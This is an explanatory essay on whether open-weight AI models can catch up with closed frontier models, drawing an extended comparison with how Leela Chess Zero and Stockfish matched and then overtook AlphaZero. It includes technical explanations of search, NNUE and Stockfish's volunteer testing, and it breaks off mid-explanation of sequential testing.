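# Can open-weight AI models keep pace with closed ones? The comparison with Stockfish and AlphaZero

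## The question and the argument from chess

In December 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine (chess-playing program). AlphaZero had started with only the rules of chess and trained for four hours by playing against itself. It later won a longer match against Stockfish by 574.5 points to 425.5, as McGourty reported in *AlphaZero really is that good* (2018). DeepMind never released AlphaZero, and within a few years volunteers had built stronger engines.

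General AI models, which write text and code and carry out tasks on a computer, now show a similar split. A few companies own the most capable models and sell access to them without releasing the models themselves. Other developers publish models that anyone can download and run, but these have so far been months behind the best private ones. Whether they catch up matters to customers, who would pay less if they did, and to governments, because nobody can recall a published model and users can remove its safeguards.

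The chess precedent is one reason for expecting them to draw level. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A closed system took the lead over the best open engine.
2. Open projects learned its method and rebuilt it for themselves.
3. The open engines then passed it.
4. General AI models resemble chess engines in the respects that made this possible.
5. Therefore open AI models will catch and pass the closed models that now lead.

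The history is sound, although "passed it" is less certain than it sounds, because nobody outside DeepMind can test AlphaZero against a current engine. Comparisons therefore rest on estimates. One contributor to a Lichess forum thread, *Was Alphazero beating Stockfish BS?*, estimated that Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open engine modeled on AlphaZero, were both nearly 100 points above AlphaZero on the Elo rating scale. An engine with a 100-point lead would be expected to score about 64 percent in a match.

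The weak step in the argument is the claim that AI resembles chess, which depends on why the open engines caught up. If they caught up because DeepMind published its method, the argument works for AI only as long as the leading companies publish or leak theirs. If they caught up because volunteers could gather enough computing power, the price of training a general model matters a great deal. Open engines also had a fixed target, the version of AlphaZero that DeepMind had described in 2018, whereas the best closed AI model changes every few months.

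Cost is the most obvious difference. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi observes that the hardware and energy for training a model cost vastly more than those for a traditional open-source project, and asks who will pay. But people once raised the same objection about chess. After AlphaZero's win, a commentary on Lichess, a free chess site, predicted that the hardware needed to create such engines would stay far beyond the budget of hobbyists or average-sized companies. It allowed that a large network of volunteers' computers "could work", and that approach did work. So when an open project looks too expensive, that is weak evidence against it until someone has calculated the cost.

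### Weights, training and degrees of openness

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other, and training is the search for good weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, partly with hand-picked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make whatever earned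 a high score more likely. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a trained model is a separate expense from training it. Each answer requires computation, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they reply need much more of it. A developer that publishes its weights gives away the result of training, but whoever downloads them has to pay to run the model.

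Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and paid access for other people's software, to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. A model is *closed* when its weights stay with the developer, even if paying customers can fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own purposes) on the developer's machines. A model is *open-weight* when anyone can download the weights and run them.

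*Open-source* is a stricter term, and most models that carry the label do not qualify. In software, it means that everyone can read the code, change it and pass it on. For AI models, the equivalent would include the training code and a full account of the data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without these. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and no training code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. There are exceptions, such as the national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code.

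This distinction matters for the comparison with chess. Stockfish's contributors work on the complete source code, so any of them can improve the next version. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can adapt it, often with good results, but lacks the data and code that produced it. A successor trained from scratch has to come from the original developer or another organisation with similar resources.

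As of December 2026, the main closed developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies lead in open-weight models: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen). Amazon has joined them from the United States with Ergo. OpenAI also published two open-weight models in August 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Ergo 177 days behind. The frontier means the highest capability that any released model has reached. All of these open-weight developers are companies, whereas volunteers develop Stockfish.

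### Three answers

At an industry event in 2026, an AI executive compared open models to a "pack of wolves" chasing the closed ones. RedMonk (2026), a software-industry analyst firm, used the comparison to ask whether open models will ever catch up and, if so, how quickly. The gap is usually measured by the lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. The lag could shrink to nothing and perhaps reverse, stay roughly the same, or grow.

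A famous early claim that open models would overtake closed ones came from inside Google. In May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, by a Google researcher who thought that open-source developers were already "lapping" Google and OpenAI and would eventually eclipse OpenAI. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it.

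The memo's author based the argument on events of the previous two months. Early in March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a capable model that Meta had trained, leaked to the public. Hobbyists could then improve it cheaply using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry. LoRA leaves each table unchanged and learns a correction to it, built by multiplying two thin tables. For a table of *d* rows and *d* columns, the correction takes 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*², where *r* is a small number that the user picks. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, that is about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Such a correction cost around $100 for the most popular model sizes, and people could share corrections and stack them. The author concluded that many people making quick improvements to small models would outpace a company that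 retrained a giant one from scratch and discarded the accumulated improvements each time. As evidence, the author cited Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley that people either preferred to ChatGPT or liked equally well in more than half of comparisons.

This was a real discovery about the cost of adapting a model, but it was poor evidence about the cost of making one, because most of the projects in the memo started from weights that Meta had paid to train. One of the most impressive, Vicuna, also learned from conversations that users had held with ChatGPT. Harder tests also contradicted the claim that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four standard tests into one score for models of that period. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, scored 75.7, while Llama 2, the strongest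 open-weight model of mid-2023, scored 39.9. The first open-weight model to close that gap was Llama 3.1, in July 2024. It was made by a very large company and had 405 billion weights, about twenty times the size recommended by the memo's author, who had advised against building such large models.

Predictions of this kind have continued. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one popular index to predict that the gap would close on that date. On 3 December, Raschka put the closest open-weight model 93 days behind.

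The second answer is that open models follow at a roughly steady distance. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The idea entered the debate more quietly than the Google memo, partly as a working assumption. In 2025 the post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* criticized several well-known forecasts for ignoring open models, which then trailed by about a year according to an estimate it cited. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that a minor laboratory might release the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, though he thought this far from guaranteed. He also doubted that it would matter, arguing that once AI systems speed up AI research, a year "is so long that it means irrelevance".

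His reply relies on the fact that a constant lag in time means a constant gap in capability only if the rate of progress stays the same. Suppose closed models gain 12 points a year on some scale, and open models are four months behind. The gap is then 4 points. If closed models come to gain 36 points a year, the same lag becomes a gap of 12 points, so open models can fall further behind in capability while staying four months behind in time.

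The gap between open and closed models can widen and narrow even if its average stays steady. Cloutier and colleagues describe cycles in which a closed laboratory finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and narrow the gap. Open models will therefore seem to be falling behind if the gap is measured just after a jump, and about to win if it is measured late in the cycle.

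Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case that open models would fall behind. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that open models had succeeded until then because the leading laboratories published their techniques for newcomers to follow, and that the laboratories had now stopped publishing. He also expected the old techniques to stop working as developers ran short of text to train on. He thought the next advance would be something like the self-play of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself, and that whoever found the equivalent for language models would keep it secret. In the essay's chapter on security, he forecast "far more divergence ahead", with a few American laboratories holding an advantage equivalent to ten or a hundred times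 their rivals' compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training), unless the secrets leaked.

He expected the change within "the next couple years", which have now passed. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) marked this forecast wrong, with leading Chinese models some three to six months behind. That is fair as a judgment of the outcome, but it is less clear that his reasoning was wrong, because he had made an exception for leaks, and the methods did get out somehow. OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model the following January. If such copying became harder, his argument would be relevant again. Rising costs could also make open and closed models diverge without any secrecy, because fewer developers could afford to make each advance and then give it away.

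### Last year's best, today's best and good enough

People who disagree about whether open models are "catching up" are often talking about different things. Some mean that an open-weight model now does what the best closed model did a year ago. Open models often catch up in this sense. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests after 4.8 months, and Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The chess engines that beat the AlphaZero of 2018 caught up in this sense too.

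Matching *today's* best model is harder, because closed labs keep releasing better ones. In the latest of the three eras that Cloutier and colleagues studied, which began in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a model every 51 days on average, so nearly three more could appear in the 4.8 months that Kimi K2.6 needed. Cloutier and colleagues also found that the time open models take to match the first closed model of each new era has halved from one era to the next. But this trend measures how quickly open models match a fixed model, so it is compatible with their never matching the best closed model of the day. Even an open model that matches the best closed one on tests may be less useful in practice. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests in August 2026, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work.

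Customers also need to know whether an open model is good enough for the job. Mozilla's analysis suggests that both kinds are good enough for tasks that would take a person under eight hours, and that closed models do better on tasks of eight to twelve hours. Buyers seem to have noticed, since companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues report that by August the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's programming interface was handling at the end of March.

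Figures like these show that many buyers find the cheaper models sufficient. They are weak evidence that those models are as capable as closed ones, because a model can win most of the routine work on price while falling further behind the most capable models. The work that customers want done also changes. When closed models can handle a week-long project, some customers will start giving them such projects, and a model that was good enough in the spring may not be by the autumn.

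## How AlphaZero beat Stockfish and how volunteers copied it

### How Stockfish chose a move in 2017

A chess program needs a way to judge positions and a way to look ahead. In 2017 Stockfish judged positions quickly and roughly, and made up for it by examining an enormous number of them. Its judgment came from a formula that people had written, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint that announced AlphaZero, describe as a weighted sum:

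value(*s*) = φ(*s*) · *w*

Here *s* is the position and φ(*s*) is a list of numbers describing it, such as how much material each side has, how sound the pawns are and how safe the kings are. The list *w* holds a weight for each number. Stockfish's developers set these weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program multiplied each number by its weight and added up the results. Because the sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, Stockfish played out any pending captures before computing it.

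Stockfish applied the formula at the end of each line of play, then worked backward, choosing the best move for each side at every turn. No computer can follow every line, but a technique called alpha-beta pruning skips many of them without changing the answer. Suppose the program has calculated that one move keeps the game level. If it then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a rook, it can stop analysing the second move, which is already worse than the first whatever the other replies may be. This saves the most work when the program examines good moves first, so Stockfish had many rules for ordering moves, and others for dropping lines that were probably bad. It also stored positions it had already analysed in a hash table and looked up endgames with few pieces in a precomputed database. All this let it examine about 70 million positions a second.

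### How AlphaZero chose a move

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and used none of these techniques. A neural network replaced both the formula and the rules for ordering moves:

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

The network *f* takes in the position *s* and gives two outputs. The first, *p*, is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, reflecting how promising the move looks before any search. The second, *v*, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win.

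A tree search then tests these first impressions. It makes many passes, each of which starts from the position on the board and follows a series of moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program carries the forecast back up the path, updating the average for every move along the way. To decide which move to follow at each step, the program picks the one with the highest value of a formula that Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out:

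*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N*<sub>total</sub> / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average forecast from all the passes through the move. *P* is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated the position. *N* is the number of passes through the move, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number through the position before it. *c* sets how much the program explores. It started at 1.25 in the settings that Matthew Lai (2018), who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, posted in the forum thread *Alphazero news*.

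Suppose a position has had 100 passes and *c* is 1.25. Move A has an average forecast of 0.20, a first-sight probability of 0.5 and 60 passes, so the formula gives 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Move B has a lower average, 0.10, and a lower probability, 0.3, but only 10 passes, so it gets 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44. The next pass therefore tries B. If B's average stays low, its bonus shrinks with each pass it receives, and the search returns to A. When the passes run out, the program plays the move that received the most.

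### Training by self-play

The network started with random weights, so at first both its forecasts and its suggestions were worthless. It improved by playing against itself, with 800 search passes for each move. After each game, the training software adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π<sub>a</sub> log *p*<sub>a</sub> + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast *v* with *z*, the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1). The second compares the network's probability *p*<sub>a</sub> for each move *a* with π<sub>a</sub>, the share of search passes that the move received, and adds up the results over all moves. This sum is smallest when the two sets of numbers match. If the search gave 70 percent of its passes to a move that the network had rated at 10 percent, that move adds 1.61 to the loss, and raising the network's rating to 70 percent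 would cut this to 0.25. The last term, where θ is the network's weights and λ is a small constant, discourages very large weights.

The second term best explains why the method works. Search finds things the network missed. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that favors a move because it wins a pawn, until the search finds a dangerous reply. Training teaches the network to make the better choice without searching, so the next search starts from a better network, and the cycle repeats. The method doesn't need human games because the rules of chess determine who won.

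Most of the computing went into generating the games. AlphaZero played 44 million of them in nine hours on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, while a few dozen newer TPUs adjusted the network's weights. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, which on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

### The two matches

The 2017 preprint reported that AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match and lost none. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions for Chess.com, including a long complaint from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Each program had one minute per move, which Romstad said wasted much of the work his team had put into programming when Stockfish should spend more time on a move. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested,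 with a hash table much too small for them. Romstad expected that normal conditions would have produced many more draws. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was running on what amounted to a laptop. AlphaZero did use a supercomputer for training, but it played on only four TPUs.

DeepMind ran a second match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported the result in *Science* in December 2018.

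| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in a leading engine tournament |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's processors | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
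| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Lead in Elo points | about 100 | about 52 |

The last row comes from the Elo formula. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the share of points it should score is

*S* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

and turning this round gives the lead that a score implies:

*D* = 400 · log<sub>10</sub>(*S* / (1 − *S*))

A draw counts as half a point, so in the second match AlphaZero scored 155 + 839/2 = 574.5 points out of 1,000, and *S* = 0.5745. Dividing 0.5745 by 0.4255 gives 1.350. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.1304, and 400 times this is 52 points. (The 2017 preprint prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give 120 points, but the usual Elo scale uses 10.)

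AlphaZero's lead was therefore about half as large under the better conditions, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If each game counts as an independent trial, the margin of error is about 33 points either way for the first match and 8 for the second, so the two ranges do not overlap. Romstad seems to have been right that the conditions of the first match weakened Stockfish, although longer thinking time also tends to produce more draws between strong engines. But he had not shown that Stockfish was the better program, and the second match suggests that it was not.

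To address several objections to the main match, Silver and colleagues also played AlphaZero against the newest development version of Stockfish, from January 2018, and against a version with a strong book of prepared openings. In another match, the games started from the openings used at the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which Stockfish had won. AlphaZero won all these matches, and it also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

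The objection about hardware cannot be fully settled, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them. But the advantage was smaller than Nakamura thought. Silver and colleagues estimated that a first-generation TPU was about as fast as a Titan V graphics card. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, a report for the chess company ChessBase, Albert Silver (2018) noted that a new $1,200 card performed almost as well. A home computer could hold four of those, though it would be expensive. A more lasting weakness of the evidence is that DeepMind ran every game itself and, according to Albert Silver, published only 210 of them.

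### What DeepMind published and what it kept

DeepMind published the method in unusual detail. The *Science* paper included the training settings and pseudocode, an outline of the program that a programmer can turn into working code. DeepMind kept the code and the trained weights private and applied for patents. It had still not released the code when *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reviewed the open copies.

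A forum user asked for the code and networks so that anyone could test them. Lai, speaking for himself, replied that AlphaZero relied so heavily on Google's internal systems that a release wouldn't be worth the work. He thought the ideas mattered more than the implementation, and that the pseudocode was enough for others to replicate them easily.

Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, also helped the volunteers copy it. The day after the paper came out, a programmer posting as crem noticed that its text and pseudocode seemed inconsistent about how long AlphaZero chose its moves partly at random during training games. Lai answered within fifteen minutes that it did so for the first 30 moves. He also mentioned that DeepMind's program scored results from 0 to 1, whereas the paper used −1 to 1, which affects what the exploration constant *c* should be. Details like these can take an outside team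 weeks of failed experiments to work out, but the volunteers could ask Lai.

### Leela Chess Zero

The volunteers had begun well before the *Science* paper. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a version of the same method for the board game Go, and later that month the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released an open copy called Leela Zero. According to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), its community lacked the computing power to train such a system in one place, so members ran a program at home that played training games and sent them to a server. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer who had built that project's distributed testing system, adapted Leela Zero to chess. Leela Chess Zero was first released on 9 January 2018, about five weeks after the AlphaZero preprint.

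Volunteers used their graphics cards to generate the training games. *Chessformer* (2026), which trained newer networks on Leela's games, notes that this takes far more computation than anything else in the AlphaZero method, since each position typically needs hundreds of network evaluations. The games are independent, so thousands of home computers can play them separately. The project itself needed only a central server to collect the games and train the network on them, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) explains. The organisers made joining easy, and one appeal on the chess site Lichess, *Help LCZero become the strongest chess engine on Earth*, promised that it would take ten minutes or less.

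Progress took months instead of hours. By late April 2018, Leela had reached a rating of about 2700 on good hardware, the level of a very strong grandmaster, according to Albert Silver's *Leela Chess Zero* (2018). It beat its first human grandmaster the same month. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a study of the project, traces its rise from there to the top engine tournaments and its first trophy, the second TCEC Cup, in February 2019. That month Leela lost the final of TCEC's main championship to Stockfish, 50.5 to 49.5. In May 2019 it won the next final 53.5 to 46.5, becoming the first neural-network engine to win the championship.

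The volunteers won a cup fourteen months after the preprint and the main title after seventeen. Leela's score of 53.5 percent implies a lead of 24 Elo points with a margin of error of about 31, so the 100-game match was too short to prove that Leela was the stronger engine. But Leela was clearly level with Stockfish, which had improved for more than two years since the version AlphaZero beat. Stockfish's developers responded with their own neural network, which they later trained on Leela's data.

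Romstad had warned that hobbyists could not afford this, though he allowed that a large network of volunteers might. Volunteers gave programming time as well as computing power. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) counted 1,323 changes to Leela's code and, assuming two hours for each, estimated that they would take one programmer about a year and a half of full-time work. The two hours are a guess and leave out time spent on failed experiments. Even if the true total is five times higher, a small group of enthusiasts could do that much work in their spare time.

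### What the copies cost

Costs are easier to compare in Go, because several teams copied the same system and reported what they used. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes Facebook's copy, which trained for about two weeks on 2,000 V100s, then the leading graphics processors for AI. Facebook could afford this, so it didn't need volunteers, and it released the trained network for anyone to use.

KataGo, an open engine by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computing power. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that after 19 days of training on about 27 V100 GPUs, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF, a lead of 69 Elo points. Like AlphaZero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

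Wu traced the saving to several improvements, none of which accounts for most of it. The largest got more information out of each game. AlphaZero's network learns only who won, which gives little indication of which moves were responsible. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and the final owner of each point on the board, so when it misjudges one corner, the correction applies to that corner. Training without these extra predictions took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Long searches teach the network better moves, but short ones finish more games and so provide more results to learn from, so Wu gave a quarter of the moves a full search and the rest a quick one. Without this change, training took 1.37 times as long. The six improvements he tested multiply to a factor of about 9. He suspected that this was an underestimate, because the tests lasted only two days and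 several of the gains were still growing, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to better engineering.

| System | Chips | Time | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 5 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 13–14 days | 74 |
| KataGo, first main run | about 27 V100s | 19 days | 1.4 |
| KataGo, networks of 2022 | V100s or equivalent | several runs | more than 41 |

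Chip-years are the number of chips multiplied by the running time, excluding the few TPUs that adjusted AlphaZero's weights. The figures for AlphaZero and KataGo are roughly comparable, because Silver and colleagues likened a first-generation TPU to the Titan V, which has the same processor as the V100. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go run at only 41 chip-years, which does not fit the 13 days reported in *Science*. On either figure, KataGo's first run used far fewer chip-years than AlphaZero's.

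The last row is from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which puts the training behind KataGo's later networks at over 15,000 V100-days. The project had found a way to match the earlier systems with a fiftieth of their computing power, and then used about thirty times that reduced amount to make KataGo stronger still. Better methods reduced the computing power needed to catch up with a fixed target, but the best open engine kept using more.

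The computing needed to train a strong chess engine has kept falling too. Braun trained one from scratch in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million games where AlphaZero had used 44 million. The engine scored 53 percent against Stockfish 13, from 2021. But Stockfish was severely handicapped: it could examine only 200,000 positions per move, which takes it a small fraction of a second. Braun's engine is very strong by human standards, but this result doesn't show that it matches AlphaZero.

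### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Chess and Go take little computing power to simulate, and both players can see the whole board. StarCraft II and Dota 2 are commercial video games in which players act continuously and cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. Training AI to play them well took the laboratories more time and machinery, so these games are a harder test of whether open projects can do the same.

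DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, in 2019, and ranked above 99.8 percent of the human players on the official ladder. Self-play alone was not enough, so AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million recorded human games. It then trained in a league of competing agents, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days with 32 third-generation TPUs each, or about 405,000 chip-hours in total. That is nine times as many as AlphaZero needed for chess, and the chips were much faster.

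The best-known open counterpart to AlphaStar is DI-star, from OpenDILab, a project funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Its developers released training code and trained weights, and they describe their agent as grandmaster level. But DI-star has only partly caught up. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster with all three of StarCraft II's playable races, while the first agents released for DI-star handle only one of the six possible pairings, Zerg against Zerg.

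In Dota 2, a game between teams of five, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019 after ten months of training. It played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the more than 100 characters. OpenAI never released the weights, and there seems to be no open system of similar strength.

A copy would need less compute than the original run used. OpenAI had changed the program repeatedly over those ten months, and training a new system from scratch with the final design took only two months and about a fifth of the compute. The new system won 98 percent of its games against the old one. An outside team with the same information could have expected a similar reduction, but it would still have needed far more hardware than KataGo's first run.

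Cost is probably not the only reason open projects stopped short. Chess players of all levels use engines to study their games, so a stronger engine is useful to millions of people, and volunteers could download Leela's latest network and play against it right away. Few people need a superhuman Dota team. DeepMind and OpenAI also moved on to other work soon after their victories, so volunteers had no one to compete with. Volunteers did not repeat in either game what they had done in chess, but with only two examples it is hard to separate the effect of cost from that of the lack of demand.

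## How Stockfish overtook AlphaZero

Leela's volunteers copied AlphaZero's design, but Stockfish's developers kept their own fast search and, for more than two years after AlphaZero's announcement, their hand-written formula. In January 2020 they released version 11, which still had no neural network, and announced that it was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's lead in the longer match was about 52 points, so Stockfish may have drawn level before it used a neural network. This is only weak evidence, because Stockfish's developers measure progress in games that last minutes, and DeepMind's games lasted hours.

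### A neural network for ordinary processors

The network that Stockfish eventually adopted came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 2018 the programmer Yu Nasu designed NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", to replace the evaluation formula in a shogi engine while keeping its fast search. Another programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted it to Stockfish. By early 2020 his version was clearly stronger than the original Stockfish, although it examined about half as many positions a second.

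Unlike AlphaZero's network, NNUE runs fast on an ordinary processor, because of the way it represents the board. Each input stands for a king on one square and another piece on a second square, for example "white king on g1, black knight on f4". The input is 1 if that combination is on the board and 0 if it isn't. There are 41,024 inputs, but a chess game never has more than 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs are 1 at any time. The network's first layer turns them into 256 numbers:

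*a* = *b* + Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the list of 256 weights for input *i*, the sum covers the inputs that are 1, and *b* is a fixed list of 256 numbers. The first layer has 256 × 41,024, or about 10.5 million, weights, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The engine does the sum twice, once for each side's king.

When the black knight moves from f4 to d3, one input changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The engine can therefore reuse the old result:

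*a*<sub>new</sub> = *a*<sub>old</sub> − *w*<sub>f4</sub> + *w*<sub>d3</sub>

With all the pieces on the board, computing *a* from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. The update takes 512 additions and subtractions, plus another 256 if a piece is captured. A king move changes every input on that king's side of the calculation, so the engine has to recompute that half, but most moves aren't king moves. The later layers are small enough to recompute every time. The whole network uses small whole numbers, and a modern processor can add many of those in one step.

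Stockfish's developers tested a 2023 version with the updating switched off. Its speed fell from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million, and it lost about 68 Elo points, according to *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements.

The project adopted NNUE on 6 August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on millions of positions, each paired with its evaluation from a moderate-depth search. The network thus learned to predict immediately what would otherwise take a search to find, much as AlphaZero's did. The network gained 93 points over the old formula in 60,000 fast single-threaded games, and 89 points in 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight threads. Version 12 followed on 2 September, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reported an estimated gain of 130 points over version 11. That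 gain includes other improvements made since January.

That August, Stockfish's developers limited the network to positions where both sides had roughly equal material and kept the old formula, which was quicker, for the rest. This made the engine up to 10 percent faster, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of the Chessprogramming wiki. They removed the formula in Stockfish 16.1.

### Training on Leela's evaluations

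NNUE can only be as good as the evaluations it learns from. Stockfish could produce these with its own search, but Leela's much larger network evaluated a single position more accurately. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the Leela team supplied billions of positions evaluated by Leela, and Stockfish's developers combined them with billions of their own. In the Stockfish announcement, the developers called the freedom to use and combine the two collections "essential for the progress made".

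Stockfish's developers have relied more on Leela since then. For Stockfish 18, they built a training system that could use over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, the current release, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all re-evaluated by a strong Leela network.

Training one model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. It suits chess engines because the large network is needed only during training. Leela evaluates each training position once, in advance, on graphics cards, and Stockfish's small network then runs on a home computer about a million times a second. Training the small network also takes little compute. For version 14, Gary Linscott, who had started Leela Chess Zero, and Tomasz Sobczyk began a new training program that could produce a good network in a couple of hours.

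It is hard to tell how much Leela's data added. Version 14 was 67 to 77 points stronger than version 13 in the project's tests, but those figures also include the effect of a larger and better-designed network.

Stockfish benefited from DeepMind's papers through Leela, but the order of events suggests that AlphaZero wasn't responsible for all of Stockfish's progress since 2017. The gains up to version 11 came from ordinary programming. NNUE developed from an older technique used in a shogi engine called Bonanza, and Stockfish's first networks could be trained using only the results of conventional searches.

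### How one change gets into Stockfish

Most improvements to Stockfish are too small for a player to notice. Version 11 contained hundreds of changes and was 50 points stronger than version 10, so the average change added only a fraction of a point. The project finds these small gains with Fishtest, a system that has sent test games to volunteers' computers since 2013. By November 2026 those computers had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

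Chance makes small differences in strength hard to measure. AlphaZero's 1,000-game match had a margin of error of about 8 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes roughly 120,000 games, even with Fishtest's more efficient scoring.

Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish. *Creating my first test*, the guide for contributors, recommends testing one small idea at a time. The contributor submits an edited copy of the code, and volunteers' machines play it against the current version, with 10 seconds for each side plus 0.1 seconds per move. Some ideas help only in very fast games, so a change that passes goes on to a second test at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. If it passes again, the contributor asks the maintainers to adopt it. They can still refuse, for example if the change would make the code much more complicated for a small gain.

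Fishtest decides when to stop by means of a sequential probability ratio test. Instead of fixing the number of games beforehand, it compares two hypotheses as results come in. In the short games, one hypothesis is that the change gains nothing and the other that it gains 2 points. In the longer games the figures are 0.5 and 2.5, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The program keeps recalculating the log-likelihood ratio:

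LLR = ln(probability of these results if the larger gain is true / probability of these results if the smaller gain is true)

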